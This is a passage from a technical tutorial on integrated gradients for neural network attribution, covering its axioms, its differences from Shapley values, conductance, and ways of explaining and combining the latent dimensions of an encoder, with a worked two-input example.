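To single out the straight line, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the network is adjusted to match. We can then shift and rescale every feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its final value is 1. The path from all zeros to all ones therefore determines the path between every other pair of points. All features on that path start at 0 and end at 1, so symmetry applies to every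 pair of them and forces the path to be straight.

This is one of several routes to the same method:

| Candidates | Properties that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
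| All methods with a baseline, on functions that have Taylor series | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi used proportionality to claim uniqueness, but their proof assumed that linearity and affine scale invariance reduce any attribution problem to cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted this assumption with the one-feature method F(x′) − F(x), which satisfies both properties but has the wrong sign.

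Symmetric monotonicity requires that if F's slope in feature i never exceeds G's slope in feature j anywhere between baseline and input, then i's attribution in F per unit of distance from the baseline doesn't exceed j's in G. For ReLU networks, the theorem needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't require derivatives. The rule for products of powers splits credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101.

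These theorems replace a false claim of uniqueness with true ones, but each assumes a property that an analyst might reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks. They doubt that any single attribution method is best, and regard the axioms that distinguish integrated gradients from other methods as a guide to where it is suitable.

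### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

The main alternative is the Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. In a network, a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its input value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. Each order traces a monotone path along the edges of a box, whereas integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input. The two methods give the same attributions for the function x₁x₂. On linear models with a zero baseline, they also agree with gradient times input and DeepLIFT, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019).

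They part company over the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂). Take the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line, the point is (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ the whole way, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). For the Shapley value, there are two orders to consider. If x₁ moves first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and x₂ then raises it to 1. If x₂ moves first, the output stays at 0 until x₁ raises it. Each feature gets the credit in one of the two orders, so the answer is (½, ½). (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Shapley values for the same function at (5, 1), but their own definition gives ½ each.)

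Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients gives x₂ no credit, although setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero. The Shapley value gives x₂ half the credit, even though small changes to x₂ would not affect the output. For example, a workshop might need one frame and one motor for each machine, and have 1 frame and 3 motors. A manager who asks which part was in short supply as the stocks built up wants the integrated gradients answer. If two suppliers are dividing the price of the finished machine, and either could have withheld all their parts, they have a good argument for using the Shapley value.

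Some further axioms favour Shapley values and others favour integrated gradients. Demand monotonicity requires that, if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this for min(x₁, x₂). At (2, 3), it attributes the whole output of 2 to x₁. At (4, 3), x₂ is the smaller input and x₁ gets 0, while the Shapley value of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.5. Friedman and Moulin (1999) showed in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* that, among additive methods with the dummy property, scale invariance and demand monotonicity characterise those that average over feature orders. Shapley values violate proportionality. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, which matches the inputs' ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46.

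Much of the disagreement is about whether a feature can be partly present. Sundararajan and Najmi split every feature into m small steps, treat each step as a separate player and compute Shapley values for all the steps. As m grows, the path traced by a random order of steps gets closer to the straight line, and for a smooth function each feature's total approaches its integrated gradients attribution. This favours integrated gradients for quantities such as brightness, which can take any intermediate value. The argument is weaker for a feature that records whether a patient carries a mutation, because that feature has no intermediate values.

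The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! orders, and even a single order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. With a black baseline, integrated gradients evaluates the network on dimmed photographs, while the Shapley value uses photographs with some pixels blacked out. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that the partly blacked-out images could distort the scores, but they didn't test this.

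All of this assumes that an absent feature takes its baseline value. A popular alternative averages the output over the data that match the features already present, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that this can break the dummy axiom. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and seven of the ten features had no effect on its output. The averaging method still gave nonzero scores to those seven features, whereas Shapley values with a baseline gave them zero. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which brings causal knowledge into the scores, argues that the four standard Shapley axioms are themselves often too restrictive for explaining models.

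### Small changes in the input

The example of the smaller number shows another weakness of integrated gradients, which is that a small change in the input can move nearly all the credit from one feature to the other. The method gives (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99), although the output differs by only 0.01. At (1, 1), the whole path lies on the kink, where the gradient is undefined, so the attributions don't exist. Between the first two points, the Shapley value changes only from ½ each to 0.495 each, because it depends on the function's outputs and not on its slopes.

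Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the kinks from ReLU or maximum units can cause such jumps. Their example is the function |x₁ − x₂| with a baseline of (0, 0). Two inputs near (1, 1) on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂ can be arbitrarily close, yet their attributions to x₁ differ by about 2. Integrated gradients therefore isn't Lipschitz continuous in general, even when the network is.

It is when the slopes themselves change gradually. Suppose the slope for feature i never exceeds M in size, the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the feature's range has width R. Then the attribution of feature i changes by at most

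M + RL/2

per unit of distance moved by the input. For x₁x₂ with both features between 0 and 1, M, L and R are all 1, so the bound is 1.5. The true attribution, x₁x₂/2, never changes faster than about 0.71, so the bound is safe but loose. A smooth network whose slopes change very quickly can have a bound too large to be of any use.

### Axioms for any single output

All six axioms are conditions on a single-output function, an input and a baseline. Neither the axioms nor the definitions of non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance involve classes, labels or probabilities. The proofs therefore hold for a latent dimension as well as for a class score, as long as the dimension is Lipschitz continuous and has a gradient at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

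Each axiom applies to one latent dimension at a time. A gene that never affects latent dimension 7 gets an attribution of exactly zero for that dimension, even if it affects latent dimension 8, and two genes may be interchangeable for one dimension but not for the other. Linearity also applies to weighted sums of latent dimensions. Implementation invariance guarantees identical attributions only for encoders that compute the same function. Way and colleagues found that retraining an autoencoder from different random weights usually changes the function, so the attributions for latent dimension 7 may also change.

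## Explaining one latent dimension

Integrated gradients requires a single output number, so it can be applied to one latent dimension at a time. To explain latent dimension j, the analyst cuts the network off at the embedding and treats the jth coordinate as the only output. Bertolini and colleagues treated latent dimensions this way, but to save computation they used plain gradients, gradients multiplied by activations, and Grad-CAM instead of integrated gradients. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the activity of a convolutional layer.

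Write hⱼ(x) for the value of latent dimension j at the input x. The attribution of input feature i for that dimension is

Aⱼᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂hⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

This is the formula from 2017 with hⱼ in place of F. Repeating the calculation for every latent dimension gives the attribution matrix, which has one row per latent dimension and one column per input feature. It has the same shape as the Jacobian, but its entries are contributions added up along the whole line from the baseline to the input rather than slopes at one point.

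The coordinate must be a differentiable function of the input. t-SNE, a popular method for arranging data points on a plane, does not provide such a function, because it places all the points of a dataset together and gives no rule for placing a new one. Jung and colleagues therefore train a small network to reproduce the t-SNE positions and then explain the network's two outputs. They also tried an existing method that computes gradients of t-SNE itself, but it took 14 hours and gave scores near zero everywhere. They acknowledge that the substitute network can match every position in the plot without using the input features in the way t-SNE did.

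### A two-input encoder

An encoder with two inputs and two latent dimensions is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = x₁x₂
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The first latent dimension is large when both inputs are large. The second measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and is zero if it doesn't. Take (0, 0) as the baseline and (2, 1) as the input. The embedding is (0, 0) at the baseline and (2, 1) at the input. (That it equals the input here is a coincidence.)

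Since h₁ is a product, each input again gets half of h₁'s value, an attribution of 1. For h₂, the inputs at the point α on the line are 2α and α. Their difference is α, which is positive for every α above 0, so the ReLU has no effect and the slopes stay at 1 and −1. Multiplying them by the changes in the inputs, 2 and 1, gives attributions of 2 and −1.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
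| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Completeness holds for each row separately, so the attributions for latent dimension j sum to hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′). Here the rows sum to 2 and 1, which are the changes in h₁ and h₂.

Like a Jacobian, the matrix is specific to one input. If we swap the two values and explain (1, 2), h₁ is still 2 and its row is still (1, 1). But x₁ never exceeds x₂ on the path from the baseline, so h₂ stays at zero and both its attributions are zero.

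### Reading down a column

A column shows how one input feature moved the whole embedding. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, named this column the feature's integrated Jacobian. They wanted to explain a network's representation of a new patient as a mixture of patients a doctor already knows, and needed to say which characteristics of the known patients mattered. They treat the embedding as a point that moves through latent space as the input moves away from the baseline. Each small step of the input moves the point slightly, and the chain rule divides that movement into one vector per input feature. Adding up a feature's vectors along the line gives its integrated Jacobian.

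In the example, the integrated Jacobian is (1, 2) for x₁ and (1, −1) for x₂. These vectors add up to (2, 1), the total shift of the embedding. Completeness for all the rows at once means that the integrated Jacobians of all the features sum to the embedding's total shift in latent space.

The column (1, 2) of the integrated Jacobian is x₁'s share of the embedding's change when both features move together. It differs from the effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 2 with x₂ fixed at either 0 or 1. With x₂ at 0, the product x₁x₂ stays at 0, so the embedding moves to (0, 2). With x₂ already at 1, the same change in x₁ moves the embedding from (0, 0) to (2, 1).

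Sanchis-Agudo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) used the rows in much the same way in fluid mechanics. In *X-CAL*, they simulated the flow around a square pillar and compressed a vertical slice of it into three latent dimensions. For each latent dimension at each moment, they computed how much the velocity at every grid point contributed to its value, averaging integrated gradients over many baselines. A row therefore sums to the latent dimension's current value minus its average over the baselines. They kept only the grid points with large attributions, which let them describe a latent dimension by regions of the flow.

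### From latent dimensions to a class score

Many classifiers end with a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. Suppose one is built on the small encoder:

S = 3h₁ − h₂.

At (2, 1) the class score is 6 − 1 = 5. By linearity, its attributions are three times the row for h₁ minus the row for h₂:

3 × (1, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 4).

They sum to 5, as completeness requires, and applying integrated gradients directly to S gives the same answer. Crabbé and colleagues prove in general that if the final step is linear, applying it to a feature's integrated Jacobian gives that feature's integrated gradient for the label. Bertolini and colleagues similarly described the maps of the latent dimensions as a basis from which to build explanations of later tasks.

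The rule applies to class scores but not to the probabilities that many classifiers compute from them. Crabbé and colleagues leave out the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, because it isn't linear.

The matrix can't be recovered from the label's attributions unless there is only one latent dimension. So although these attributions explain the label well, they are a poor guide to which features the encoder uses. The class score gives x₁ an attribution of 1 because x₁ adds 3 through h₁ and subtracts 2 through h₂. Someone who sees only the 1 can't tell this from a feature that had a small effect on h₁ and none on h₂. Cancellation can even hide a feature completely. For the score h₁ + h₂, the attributions are (3, 0), so x₂ appears irrelevant although it affects both latent dimensions.

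### What drives a dimension and what it drives

A latent dimension sits in the middle of a network, and people who ask about its importance may mean at least three different things. They may want to know which inputs determine its value, which makes the dimension the target of the attribution; how its value affects a later output, which makes it the source; or how much of an input's effect on a later output passes through it, which makes it a route. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for an attribution software library, has a similar division. "Neuron attribution" covers methods that treat a hidden unit as the target, and "layer attribution" covers those that measure hidden units' contributions to the output.

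For h₂ and the class score S = 3h₁ − h₂, the answers are:

| Question | Role of h₂ | Answer at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved h₂? | Target | x₁ by 2, x₂ by −1 |
| How did h₂ change the class score? | Source | by −1 |
| How much of each input's effect on the class score passed through h₂? | Route | −2 for x₁, 1 for x₂ |

Only the target question is about the encoder alone, so replacing or removing the classifier doesn't change its answer. The answers to the other questions depend on what comes after the embedding.

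Current work applies integrated gradients to concepts in both directions. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) traces the activation of a single concept inside an image network back to the pixels, using a black baseline. The concept is the target, and the scores measure how much each pixel contributes to its activation. *Guided by Stars* (2025), on time series classification, instead uses the concept activations as the sources and computes how relevant each concept is to the predicted class.

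With an autoencoder, the source question concerns the decoder. Suppose that a decoder for the small encoder computes

x̂₁ = ½h₁ + h₂
x̂₂ = ½h₁.

At the embedding (2, 1), the decoder reconstructs the input exactly. The latent dimension h₂ contributes 1 to the reconstruction of x₁ and nothing to that of x₂, yet x₂ has an attribution of −1 for h₂. A common way of guessing what a latent dimension means is to vary it and watch the decoder's output. An analyst who did this with h₂ would conclude that it has nothing to do with x₂.

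Sanchis-Agudo and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a test with artificial data. They used each of the three variables of the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos, to scale a fixed wave pattern, then added the patterns to make a sequence of images. An autoencoder compressed the images. When they decoded one latent dimension at a time, the results resembled blends of the original wave patterns. The attribution maps for the same latent dimensions, averaged over the same moments, had a butterfly shape. Both results could be correct, since the decoded images depend on the decoder and the attribution maps depend on the encoder.

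Jung and colleagues train a decoder alongside their encoder in one version of their method, but compute attributions for the encoder only. Explaining the reconstruction in terms of the original input would mix the effects of the encoder and the decoder. A feature could score highly because the embedding preserves it or because the decoder is good at filling it in, and the score wouldn't show which.

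### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, answered the route question with a measure called conductance. By the chain rule, the slope of a class score with respect to an input is a sum with one term for each unit in a hidden layer. Integrated gradients adds up these slopes along the line, and conductance keeps the terms separate. The conductance of latent dimension j for input feature i is

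Cⱼᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα,

with both slopes taken at the same point on the line. For S = 3h₁ − h₂, the slopes of S are always 3 and −1, so the conductances are just the rows of the attribution matrix multiplied by those weights:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Total conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Through h₂ | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Attribution for S | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Each column sums to that input's ordinary attribution for the class score, and each row sums to the total conductance of a latent dimension. The total conductances sum to the change in the score.

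With a linear score, total conductance equals the answer to the source question, 6 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. The two differ when the latent dimensions interact. For example, the score T = h₁h₂ is 2 at the embedding (2, 1). If we treat the latent dimensions as sources and apply integrated gradients to T along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) in latent space, each dimension gets half the product, which is 1.

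Conductance follows the path that the embedding actually takes as the input moves in a straight line. At the point α, the embedding is (2α², α), so h₁ rises slowly at first and faster later, while h₂ rises steadily. Most of the rise in h₁ happens when h₂ is already large, so it has a big effect on the product. The total conductance is 4/3 for h₁ and 2/3 for h₂. The straight line in latent space needs no information about the encoder, but it may pass through embeddings that no input produces.

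This also shows that conductance is a path method applied to the hidden layer. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved the equivalence and used it to simplify the calculation of total conductance:

Σₖ (slope of the score in hⱼ at step k) × (change in hⱼ since step k − 1).

This sum doesn't need the slope of each latent dimension with respect to each input. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed those slopes, and limited one of their experiments to 100 images because their program was slow.

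### How well conductance identifies important units

Simpler measures of a hidden unit's importance can even have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network that turns x into −x and passes the result through a unit that leaves it unchanged. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. An earlier measure called internal influence gives +1, because it averages the slope of the output with respect to the unit and leaves out the fall in the unit's own value. Conductance includes that fall and gives −1.

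Multiplying a unit's activation by its gradient can overstate the unit's effect on the output. If a unit with value y feeds into ReLU(y − 1) and y rises from 0 to 1.01, the output rises by 0.01, but activation times gradient is 1.01. Conductance gives 0.01. (Dhamdhere and colleagues give this example with y just below 1, but the gradient there is zero.)

Their main experiment used an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of hidden units that detect the same pattern in different places. For each of 100 photographs, they removed filters in decreasing order of conductance until the predicted class changed. On average this took 3.7 filters, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs.

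Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed filters one at a time and compared each filter's score with the resulting drop in the class score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation. Activation times gradient had the highest correlation, 0.92, but they argue that this test favours it because removing a single filter is close to computing a gradient.

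Conductance doesn't generally predict how removing a unit will change the output. For T = h₁h₂, setting either latent dimension to zero reduces the score by the full 2, while the total conductances are 4/3 and 2/3. Shrikumar and colleagues measured this discrepancy on a handwritten-digit recognition network. They reset the 10% of a layer's units that had changed most from the baseline, then compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was about 256 for conductance and 146 for the default version of DeepLIFT, the layer-by-layer method from the previous section. DeepLIFT was also much faster, taking 15 seconds rather than 564. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 didn't reduce conductance's error, so the error wasn't due to numerical approximation. Shrikumar and colleagues still hesitate to recommend DeepLIFT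 in every case, because it lacks implementation invariance.

The separate entries of the conductance table can be more useful than the totals. Lundstrom and colleagues add up each hidden unit's entries for one patch of an image to find the units through which that patch affects the output. In the small example, the patch might be x₂ alone, which contributes 3 through h₁ and 1 through h₂. They tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights, which the network classified with a confidence of 0.981. When they removed the 1% of units in one layer that mattered most for the light on the right, the attributions moved to the light on the left and the confidence rose to 0.996. When they instead removed the 1% with the highest total conductance, the attributions scattered over a broad region and the confidence fell to 0.939. This is only one photograph, but we would expect this result if the first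 set of units carried information from the light on the right.

### Conflicting names

In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues called their fast version of conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients". Captum uses the same name for ordinary integrated gradients with a hidden unit as the output, which is the method for explaining a latent dimension as a target. Captum calls conductance by its usual name and uses "Layer Integrated Gradients" for integrated gradients along the straight line in latent space. A reader of the 2018 paper who picks the matching name in Captum will therefore explain the hidden unit's activation instead of its contribution to the model's output.

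"Integrated Jacobian" also has two meanings. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) explains the similarity between two texts, which a network computes as the inner product of their embeddings. It uses the term for the full table of averaged slopes, before multiplication by the distances from the baseline. Its "attribution matrix" has a row for each part of one text and a column for each part of the other, but no latent dimensions, because the method sums over them. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies the same approach to CLIP, a pair of encoders that places images and captions in a shared latent space. Below, the integrated Jacobian is still a single column, as Crabbé and colleagues defined it.

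### Computing the matrix

The program for the whole matrix has one more loop than the program for a class score:

```
A = table of zeros with d rows and n columns
for k = 1 to m:
    p = baseline + ((k - 0.5) / m) * (x - baseline)
    for j = 1 to d:
        A[j] = A[j] + gradient of h[j] at p
for j = 1 to d:
    A[j] = A[j] * (x - baseline) / m
    gap[j] = h[j](x) - h[j](baseline) - sum(A[j])
```

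Here d is the number of latent dimensions, n the number of input features and m the number of steps. The last loop multiplies feature by feature. The program computes each gradient at the midpoint of its step, so a single step gives the exact matrix for the small encoder.

The program computes a completeness gap for every row because some latent dimensions need more steps than others. With five steps and gradients taken at the end of each step, the row for h₁ is (1.2, 1.2), which is 20% too large, while the row for h₂ is exact. A total over all the rows could hide such errors, since a positive gap in one row can cancel a negative gap in another.

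The inner loop is slow because each latent dimension needs its own backward pass at every step, for a total of m × d passes. With 50 steps, this comes to 1,500 passes per patient for the glioblastoma encoder and 50,000 for an embedding with 1,000 dimensions. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that tables of this kind are slow to compute because standard software is designed for training networks with a single loss.

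Often the analyst doesn't need the whole matrix. One row takes only m passes, and so does any fixed weighted sum of rows, because the program can compute the weighted sum of the latent dimensions first and differentiate the result. A single column, which shows how one input feature such as a gene moved the embedding, also takes m passes, however many latent dimensions there are. This requires forward-mode differentiation, which carries slopes from the input towards the output and so computes the effect of one input feature on all the latent dimensions in a single pass.

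A Captum user can get a weighted sum by accident. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* explains that a user can select a single hidden unit or a range of them, but that a range gives the attribution of their sum. Selecting both latent dimensions of the small encoder would return (3, 0) instead of two rows. By default, Captum uses 50 steps and a baseline of all zeros. Crabbé and colleagues used 200 steps and found that more steps didn't noticeably improve the result.

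### Signs and scales

A positive attribution for a class score counts as evidence for the class. For a latent dimension, it means only that the feature increased the coordinate, and the direction of increase usually has no meaning of its own. If we replace h₂ with −h₂ and change its weight in the class score from −1 to 1, the classifier computes the same function, but the row for the latent dimension changes from (2, −1) to (−2, 1). In both rows, x₁ and x₂ move the coordinate in opposite directions, and x₁ has twice the effect of x₂.

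The attributions in the row sum to the change in the latent dimension from the baseline to the input, not to its value at the input. Adding 5 to h₂ everywhere would raise it from 1 to 6 at the input and from 0 to 5 at the baseline, so its attributions would still be 2 and −1. This matters more for embeddings than for classifiers, because the embedding of a baseline such as a black photograph need not be zero. An analyst should therefore report the dimension's value at the baseline alongside the row.

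The inputs can have an effect even when the total change is zero. The combination h₁ − 2h₂ equals 0 at both the baseline and the input, but the two features have attributions of −3 and 3, which means they moved it by equal amounts in opposite directions.

Comparing rows requires even more care, because each latent dimension has its own units. Multiplying h₁ by 10 and dividing its weight in the class score by 10 leaves the score unchanged, but the row for h₁ becomes (10, 10). This doesn't mean that the inputs now matter more to h₁ than to h₂. If a classifier follows the encoder, multiplying each row by its weight puts all the rows in units of the class score. Without a classifier, the analyst can divide each row by the standard deviation of its latent dimension over the dataset, so that an attribution of 1 means a shift of one standard deviation.

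People often rescale every map to the same range before displaying them, but this discards the relative sizes needed to combine them. Bertolini and colleagues rescale their maps to run from 0 to 1 before comparing embeddings, so that their scores don't just reflect the size of the attributions. That suits their purpose, but a rescaled row generally no longer sums to the change in its latent dimension. If we divide each row of the small matrix by its largest absolute value, we get (1, 1) and (1, −½). The class score 3h₁ − h₂ would then appear to have attributions of 2 and 3.5, which sum to 5.5 instead of 5.

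## Combining the attributions of all dimensions

An attribution matrix can have a thousand rows, too many to read one by one, so analysts combine them into a single score per input feature. Every way of doing this loses information, and on the small encoder, different methods rank the two inputs differently by importance.

### Means and variances

Bertolini and colleagues describe three ways to combine the numbers in a column: the mean, the mean of the absolute values, and the variance. In the small encoder's matrix, the column for x₁ is (1, 2) and the column for x₂ is (1, −1). The mean is 1.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, the mean absolute value is 1.5 and 1, and the sample variance is 0.5 and 2. So x₁ ranks above x₂ by the first two measures but below it by the third.

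Only the mean keeps a form of completeness. By linearity, it equals the integrated gradients of the average of the latent dimensions, so the scores sum to the average change, which is 1.5 here. It also takes only m passes through the network, whereas the other two need the whole matrix. But opposite signs cancel, so x₂ scores zero even though it moved both latent dimensions.

Positive and negative attributions can't cancel in the mean absolute value, so it is zero only if a feature has no attribution for any latent dimension. Bertolini and colleagues therefore find it helpful for spotting parts of an image that the embedding fails to capture. However, the resulting map is dense, with some score for nearly every feature.

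They proposed the variance to get sparser maps, since it is large for features that affect some latent dimensions very differently from others. Suppose one gene moves a single latent dimension out of 50 by 5, and another gene moves all 50 by 0.2. The second gene has the larger mean absolute value, 0.2 against 0.1, but its variance is 0, while the first gene's is 0.5. The variance therefore ranks features with a specialised role higher, and it is zero for any feature that moves every latent dimension by the same amount, however large.

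There is a catch. The sign of a latent dimension is usually arbitrary, and replacing h₂ with −h₂ changes two of the three summaries:

| | x₁ and x₂ with h₂ | x₁ and x₂ with −h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 and 0 | −0.5 and 1 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| Sample variance | 0.5 and 2 | 4.5 and 0 |

Only the sign of h₂ has changed, which a classifier or decoder could easily undo, yet the variance now ranks x₁ far ahead of x₂. Taking absolute values before computing the variance fixes this. The columns become (1, 2) and (1, 1), with variances of 0.5 and 0 whichever sign h₂ has. Bertolini and colleagues do something similar for a different reason. A convolutional layer has many channels at each location, so they merge the channels first and the latent dimensions second. To find the features that dominate an embedding, they recommend absolute values for one of these steps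 and the variance for the other, because using the variance for both often left too little on the map.

The scale of the scores also matters. Their proof that the variance gives sparser maps assumes that all scores lie between 0 and 1, and they rescale the maps before measuring sparsity or comparing embeddings. The result can fail on raw scores, as it does for x₂, whose variance of 2 is larger than its mean absolute value of 1. Without rescaling, the latent dimension with the largest scale also dominates every summary. If we multiply h₁ by 10, the mean absolute values become 6 and 5.5 and come mostly from h₁.

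Bertolini and colleagues also average the variance over the locations in an image to get one number for the whole embedding, which they call its conciseness. A high value means that the maps of different latent dimensions mark different places. With scores between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed ¼. The image classifiers Inception V3 and ResNet18, with 2,048 and 512 latent dimensions, came close to this limit. AlexNet, with 9,216, fell well below it after training, which they interpret as redundancy. A high value is less informative than a low one, because they had rounded every score to 0 or 1, and random 0s and 1s would also have a variance of about ¼. Inception V3 and ResNet18 scored close to the limit even before training.

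### Label-free importance

All three summaries treat the latent dimensions alike. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead weight each dimension by its value at the input. They started from classifiers, where an analyst could weight every class's map by the probability of that class instead of showing only the map for the most probable class. If one class has nearly all the probability, the result is close to that class's ordinary map. If the probability is spread over several classes, all of their maps contribute.

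An embedding has no probabilities, so the latent values take their place:

bᵢ = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) × Aⱼᵢ.

Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that weighting each latent dimension's attribution by the dimension's value usually makes sense because a latent dimension is typically the activation of a unit. An inactive ReLU unit has the value 0 and drops out of the sum, and the most active units get the most weight.

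The analyst doesn't need the whole matrix for this. By linearity, the weighted sum of the rows equals the integrated gradients of a single function,

g(u) = h(x)·h(u) = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) × hⱼ(u),

where u moves from the baseline to the input while h(x) stays fixed. This is the inner product of the final embedding with the embedding of the moving input. One run of m passes gives the label-free importance of every input feature, however many latent dimensions there are.

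Completeness carries over directly. The scores sum to the change in g, so

Σᵢ bᵢ = g(x) − g(x′) = ‖h(x)‖² − h(x)·h(x′).

The first term is the squared length of the embedding, and the second vanishes if the baseline's embedding is zero. For the small encoder, the embedding at (2, 1) is (2, 1), so the scores are

2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (2, −1) = (4, 1).

The scores sum to 5, which is 2² + 1². A program that lets both copies of the embedding vary computes the integrated gradients of the squared length instead. This generally gives different scores, but it also gives (4, 1) on the small encoder, so this example wouldn't reveal the mistake.

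The arbitrary signs of the latent dimensions don't affect the scores. Flipping the sign of h₂ flips both its row and its weight, so the scores stay at (4, 1). Rotating the latent space doesn't change the scores either, which matters for the later question of whether single latent dimensions mean anything. The scores still depend on the units, though, and more strongly than before. Multiplying h₁ by 10 multiplies both its row and its weight by 10, so its contribution grows a hundredfold and the scores become (202, 199).

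Label-free importance discards any latent dimension that is zero at the input. Suppose the encoder had a third latent dimension, h₁ − 2h₂. At (2, 1) it is zero only because the effects of the two inputs, −3 and 3, cancel. Its weight would still be zero, so the scores would stay at (4, 1).

### Measuring along the embedding's own shift

The label-free score of a feature is also the inner product of the embedding with the feature's integrated Jacobian, which is the feature's column in the matrix. Crabbé and colleagues had used a close relative a year earlier, in a method called SimplEx. They ask how much of the embedding's total shift from the baseline each feature accounts for. With jᵢ for the integrated Jacobian of feature i, the projected Jacobian is

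pᵢ = (h(x) − h(x′))·jᵢ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖².

A feature's value is positive if it moved the embedding in the direction of the overall shift and negative if it moved the embedding in the opposite direction. A feature that moved the embedding at right angles to the shift gets a value of zero, no matter how large the movement was. The integrated Jacobians sum to the total shift, so the projected Jacobians sum to 1.

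For the small encoder, x₁ gets (2, 1)·(1, 2)/5 = 4/5 and x₂ gets (2, 1)·(1, −1)/5 = 1/5. These are the label-free scores divided by 5. The two methods agree because the embedding of the baseline is zero. If we add 5 to h₂ everywhere, the embedding moves from (0, 5) to (2, 6). The shift is still (2, 1), and the projected Jacobians are still 4/5 and 1/5. But the label-free weights are now 2 and 6, and the scores change to

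2 × (1, 1) + 6 × (2, −1) = (14, −4).

The second input's score has changed from slightly positive to negative. The better answer depends on how people use the embedding. The added 5 affects a search engine that compares embeddings by their inner products, and label-free importance reflects that. The projected Jacobian is the safer choice for a clustering program that uses only the distances between embeddings, because the added 5 doesn't change those distances.

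SimplEx itself applies the projection to the known patients whose embeddings it mixes to approximate a new patient's, and divides the credit among their features. Suppose a doctor knows two patients with inputs (1, 3) and (3, 0). The small encoder gives them the embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 3), and two thirds of the first plus one third of the second makes (2, 1), the embedding of the new patient. Projecting the known patients' integrated Jacobians onto the new patient's shift and multiplying by the mixture weights gives:

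| Known patient | Weight in the mixture | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| (3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0 |

The four shares add up to 1. Summed over both patients, x₁ gets 3/5 and x₂ gets 2/5, compared with 4/5 and 1/5 when we explain the new patient directly. Both results are correct, because the known patients reach the same place in latent space from different inputs, so their features should get different shares.

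### Comparison with chosen examples

Label-free importance explains why an embedding resembles itself. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) object that this resemblance may mean little to a person. People are more likely to ask why an image is close to pictures of dogs, or why it is closer to dogs than to cats. In their method, COCOA, the user picks one set of examples called the corpus and another called the foil. COCOA explains the input's average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil. They measure similarity by the cosine, the inner product of two embeddings after scaling both to length one.

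Lin and colleagues prove that this number is the inner product of the input's scaled embedding with a fixed direction, which points towards the corpus and away from the foil. COCOA is therefore closely related to the two previous methods. Each method attributes movement along a chosen direction in latent space to the input features.

The choice of direction can change the ranking completely. We can let the first known patient, with embedding (3, 0), be the corpus and the second, with embedding (0, 3), be the foil. The small encoder's baseline has an embedding of zero, for which the cosine is undefined, so we use plain inner products, a version that Lin and colleagues also tested. The direction is then (3, −3), and the scores for the new patient are

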